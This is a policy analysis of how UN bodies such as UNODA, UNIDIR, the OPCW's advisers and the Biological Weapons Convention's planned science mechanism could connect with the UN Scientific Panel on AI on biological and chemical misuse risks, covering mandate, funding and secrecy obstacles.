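UNODA's most likely route into the UN's civilian AI work is the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which a committee of senior UN officials created in October 2020, with ITU and UNESCO in charge. CEB's *HLCP Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence (2020-2025)*, a short history by the board that brings together the heads of UN organisations, lists the group's purposes as exchanging information, building expertise inside the UN and helping agencies work together to support governments.

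In 2022 the group wrote ten principles for the UN's own use of AI. It then produced a white paper on AI governance, published by CEB (2024), with an annex of existing instruments related to AI or that could apply to it. The UN offered the paper to the Advisory Body while the Body was working on its final report. The group later compiled an online collection of more than 700 AI initiatives.

The senior officials' committee gave up responsibility for the group in 2025 because it meant its working groups to be temporary. The group continued as a permanent arrangement, with ITU and UNESCO as its secretariat. According to ITU's *UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI*, it has more than 50 members from across the UN. Governments named the group in resolution 79/325 when they asked the Secretary-General to draw on the whole UN system to support the Panel and the Dialogue.

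With that many members, the group may well include UNODA, but CEB's history names only ITU and UNESCO, so it does not show whether UNODA is a member. By contrast, the Panel named everyone in its secretariat, and UNODA was not among them.

Membership of the group would give UNODA a legitimate way to raise biological misuse with the agencies that support the Panel, but no say over the Panel's agenda. The group coordinates more than 50 organisations with very different interests, and its best-known products are a catalogue of projects and work on the UN's own use of AI, so a member would have to push hard to make weapons a priority.

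### The Office for Disarmament Affairs and military AI

UNODA's own AI work has grown quickly since the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI in December 2024. A year later the Assembly adopted a follow-up, resolution 80/58. UNODA (2026) sent a letter inviting academics, companies and civil society to the informal exchanges in Geneva that the resolution provided for. UNODA would organise the exchanges and write a factual summary for the First Committee.

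The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) called them the first gathering of their kind under UN auspices. The agenda, UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), began with the Secretary-General's report on military AI and a recorded message from Izumi Nakamitsu, the head of UNODA.

UNODA had invited scientists and technical experts in general, so the format did not exclude Panel members. Any who attended would have done so as individuals, because the Panel may not work on military AI. UNODA's staff can more easily draw on the Panel's work, since they need no one's permission to read and use its findings on what civilian models can do.

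UNODA runs the UN's discussions on military AI and houses the support unit for the Biological Weapons Convention, so it already employs people who work on each subject. Governments gave it those tasks through separate decisions, with separate meetings and budgets. UNODA's section of the UN's proposed budget for 2026 describes plans to coordinate with other parts of the UN that work on peace and security and with specialised agencies. Those plans could cover AI and biology, but they do not commit UNODA to working with ODET or the Panel.

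### Designing science advice for the Biological Weapons Convention

The most important talks on biological misuse are in the Biological Weapons Convention's working group, whose purpose the leaders endorsed in the Pact for the Future. The treaty's 2022 review conference created the group and asked it to prepare two mechanisms, one to give the parties scientific advice and one to help countries cooperate on peaceful biology. The group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) repeats those decisions, which require the group to make recommendations before either mechanism can be set up.

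By August 2026, the plan for the scientific mechanism was fairly detailed. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), Richard Guthrie's daily account of the talks for CBW Events, describes a Review Group that would discuss new science and a smaller Reporting Committee. The parties could also set up fixed-term working groups, and AI would be an obvious subject for one. The experts would serve in a personal capacity, like the members of the Scientific Panel.

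Delegates agreed in August that the Review Group should report to the parties every year, with a compilation for the review conference every five years. Some governments had wanted only the review conference to consider the reports. Annual reporting matters a great deal for AI. The Scientific Panel reported a range of doubling times for the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete, and six months is within that range. At that rate, the length would grow fourfold in a year and about a thousandfold in five years.

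The mechanism could also address subjects that are closed to the Scientific Panel. The convention bans biological weapons made by governments as well as by terrorists, so its experts could discuss military use of AI. They could also compare AI with other developments in biology. Khotcholava argued in November that measures to strengthen the convention should cover the full range of biological threats, including threats to agriculture and materiel. The Scientific Panel could not cover that range because it studies only AI.

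Several questions were still open at the end of August:

- how to balance the experts by region and gender, on which the United States alone declined to join a compromise;
- what to do about an expert who fails to declare a conflict of interest;
- whether decisions inside the new arrangements would need consensus;
- what role the parties' annual meeting should have.

The mechanism's usefulness could depend on whether the parties must approve its scientific findings by consensus. If they must, one government could block a sentence about AI that it dislikes. The Scientific Panel avoids this problem because its members agree on their report among themselves, and governments receive it only when it is finished.

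Draft text that the chair read out in August would have review conferences assess the mechanism's work and decide whether to renew its mandate, according to a United Nations transcript. Like the Panel, the mechanism would therefore have to show results to continue.

### Progress and remaining obstacles

The chair, Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, opened the August session by citing recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned of a gap between such capabilities and governments' ability to prevent misuse. He did not suggest asking the Scientific Panel for help, and CBW Events' account does not mention the Panel.

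That silence is weaker evidence than the Panel's list of staff, because delegates did much of their work that week in small groups behind closed doors, including a group on science led by Pakistan. Someone may have brought up the Panel there. The silence shows only that the Panel had no visible part in the public negotiations seven weeks after it published its report.

The treaty's support unit calculated that delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text by the end of the session, including passages agreed only in informal talks. This agreement was provisional because, under the usual diplomatic practice, governments can abandon all the agreed paragraphs if they fail to agree on the whole report. On the first day of the session, several delegations reopened passages that they had accepted in informal talks.

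Disputes over export licences could also delay the science mechanism's advice on chatbots. Many governments see the decisions on science and on cooperation as a package, so delegates have kept the two closely parallel. On cooperation, developing countries want easier access to biological materials and technology, while exporters want to keep control of their own licences.

Funding is another obstacle. The fund for the cooperation mechanism would rely on voluntary contributions, and the United States objected to donations from those not party to the treaty, such as the European Union. The Netherlands warned that it would probably not contribute if the European Union could not.

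Progress had been slow for much of the year. According to CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026), Russia's delegation described the discussion in February as only a first reading of the text, and the chair firmly rejected that view. Iran and Russia raised most of the objections in the sessions before August. Because the group works by consensus, either country could block the report.

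Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, was optimistic in August but warned that the process could collapse without an agreement. A few delegates had begun to wonder privately whether another forum might work better. Guthrie thought the Geneva Protocol of 1925 would be an obvious candidate. Scientific advice could support investigations of alleged use under the Protocol, and its parties would not have to negotiate a matching package on cooperation. But the Protocol bans only use, so it would be poorly suited to advice on how AI affects weapons development.

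The working group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December. Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week and to give the new mechanisms enough people and resources, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. The parties' annual meeting, due on 14–16 December, was to set the dates for the 2027 review conference. Meyer had suggested writing the recommendations so that the conference could put some of them into effect at once. Otherwise parts of the work might have to wait for the next conference, in 2032.

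### UN bodies that attend the biological weapons talks

The BWC Meeting of States Parties (2025) recorded that UNODA, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) and the UN's crime and justice research institute, UNICRI, attended in December 2025. They attended under a rule that admits the United Nations, and ODET staff could presumably do the same. The record does not name ODET, but its wording does not rule out other UN participants. The Panel could not have attended, because the Assembly appointed its members two months later.

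UNIDIR has done the most to connect the science with the diplomacy. During the August session, it and the convention's support unit held two discussions for governments and outside experts on how scientific tools could help the treaty and how to design a lasting advisory mechanism (UNIDIR, 2026). UNIDIR is also publishing a series of technical briefs on new technologies and the convention. It would be a natural go-between for the Panel because it does research and can discuss military subjects.

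UNICRI could also link the AI bodies with the disarmament institutions. It works on crime rather than war, runs a centre on AI and robotics in The Hague and has long helped countries reduce chemical and biological risks. This work is close to the misuse of civilian AI by non-State actors, which the Panel considers within its mandate.

### The OPCW's scientific advisers

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board is already the equivalent body for chemical weapons. Its 25 experts serve in a personal capacity. The board sets up temporary working groups on particular subjects, usually for about two years, including one on AI. The groups report through the board, and the Director-General can pass their advice on to governments.

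The OPCW is interested in AI as a tool as well as a danger. In October 2024 it held a conference with Morocco in Rabat on how AI could help carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. AI can help chemists identify unknown substances, and the OPCW relies on laboratories to analyse samples. Its advisers therefore have practical reasons to follow the technology closely, and they know far more about toxic chemicals than anyone on the Scientific Panel appears to.

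There is no formal channel between the two groups. The OPCW is a separate organisation with its own members and budget, and it does not belong to the board of UN chief executives whose committee created the inter-agency group on AI. Its general cooperation agreement with the UN dates from 2000 and was not written with an AI panel in mind. Scientists from the two groups could still talk informally, and nobody would have to record those conversations. The working group's final report will be better evidence of a link, because its references will show whether its members used the Panel's work.

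The Panel has more to gain from such contact than the OPCW does. The Panel's July report lacked findings on chemical misuse, which the OPCW's advisers could help it reach.

### The yearly report on science and disarmament

The Secretary-General's report on science, technology and disarmament is the simplest place to connect the AI bodies with the disarmament institutions. The General Assembly requests the report through a resolution that India leads in the First Committee, and UNODA prepares it. No clause restricts the report to either civilian or military uses.

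UNODA could use the report to summarise the Panel's evidence on what AI models can do and explain what that means for the two conventions. It would not need a new mandate or the Panel's consent, because the Panel's work is public. The report usually appears in July or August, so UNODA had only weeks to include findings published on 1 July in the 2026 edition. The 2027 edition will better show whether UNODA draws on them.

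A chapter in a UN report is a modest link, because information flows in only one direction. But it would at least bring the Panel's findings to First Committee diplomats, few of whom are likely to have attended the Global Dialogue.

### INHR's recommendations

INHR, a non-profit based in Geneva and the United States, came close to proposing a link in December 2025. Its *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) contains 20 proposals on the combination of AI and biology. The text came out of an unofficial dialogue among American, Chinese and other experts, including retired generals and diplomats. Fourteen organisations endorsed it, among them Johns Hopkins University's health security centre, Tianjin University's biosecurity centre, St Petersburg State University and a military think tank in India.

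The most relevant proposal, number 17, is that governments consider a process or mechanism to give the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention expert support on weapons risks from AI and other new technologies. The working group was already negotiating a similar science mechanism, so the proposal is useful mainly as evidence that experts from rival countries support the idea.

INHR did not mention the Scientific Panel, the Global Dialogue or ODET. The General Assembly had created the Panel and the Dialogue four months earlier, so INHR could have given them a role, although the Panel's members had not yet been appointed. The heading above proposal 17 refers to chemical and biological threats, but the proposals beneath it do not mention the Chemical Weapons Convention or the OPCW.

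Two of INHR's other ideas address the problem inside governments. Each country would name an agency to connect its national security, health and AI safety officials and to serve as the contact for other governments. This could help as much as any change at the UN, because the officials a country sends to the Global Dialogue may never discuss their work with those it sends to the biological weapons talks.

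### Mandate, money and secrecy

Any direct link would have to overcome objections about the Panel's mandate, the cost and governments' secrets. How serious these objections are depends on the kind of link.

| Possible link | Mandate | Money | State secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNODA lends the Panel a rapporteur | Allowed, though some governments may object | Part of one official's time | Little difficulty, since the Panel uses existing research |
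| The Panel consults biological and chemical weapons experts for a brief | Allowed informally by resolution 79/325 | Cost of meetings, which donors could cover | Experts would have to leave out confidential information |
| The biological convention's new mechanism invites Panel members to its meetings | The parties would decide, once the mechanism exists | The mechanism needs its own funding first | Panel members could not work on State programmes |
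| Governments share reports of attempted misuse | Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue has this task | Permanent staff and secure systems | A serious difficulty |

The objection about mandate is weakest against consultation, because the non-military clause does not restrict whom the members may talk to. A specialist who works mainly on State weapons programmes can still explain why a terrorist would find a particular kind of AI help useful. Russia or another government might protest anyway, but the members could reduce that risk by publishing the question they asked.

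The Panel's independence is a better reason to keep some distance. According to the United Nations, Guterres told members at the Panel's first meeting in March that their assessments should be independent of every institution, including the UN itself. The experts in the biological convention's mechanism would also serve in a personal capacity, but governments would nominate them. A joint report would expose the Panel to negotiations over who was qualified to write it. Asking those experts to comment on a draft would bring most of the benefit of a joint report with much less risk.

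Cost should not prevent a modest link. The Panel's secretariat already borrows staff from five other UN bodies to serve as rapporteurs, and UNODA could lend someone on similar terms. Neither the Panel, which has no dedicated budget, nor the convention's tiny support unit could afford a permanent joint office.

Secrecy is the hardest objection to answer because some of the most useful information would come from intelligence agencies, defensive laboratories and AI companies. INHR recommended that governments set up lasting arrangements to share information about these threats, partly to support counter-terrorism. The Panel would be the wrong place for that because its purpose is to publish evidence for everyone, and governments would not give secrets to 40 independent experts from more than 30 countries. A small group of governments could share this information among themselves and release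 general findings for the Panel to use.

The Panel's next annual report is due by May 2027, probably before the biological convention's science mechanism is running. The Panel could start by asking the OPCW's advisers and UNIDIR, who are available now, to comment on two or three draft pages. It is already free to consult them, and the request would need no decision by governments.
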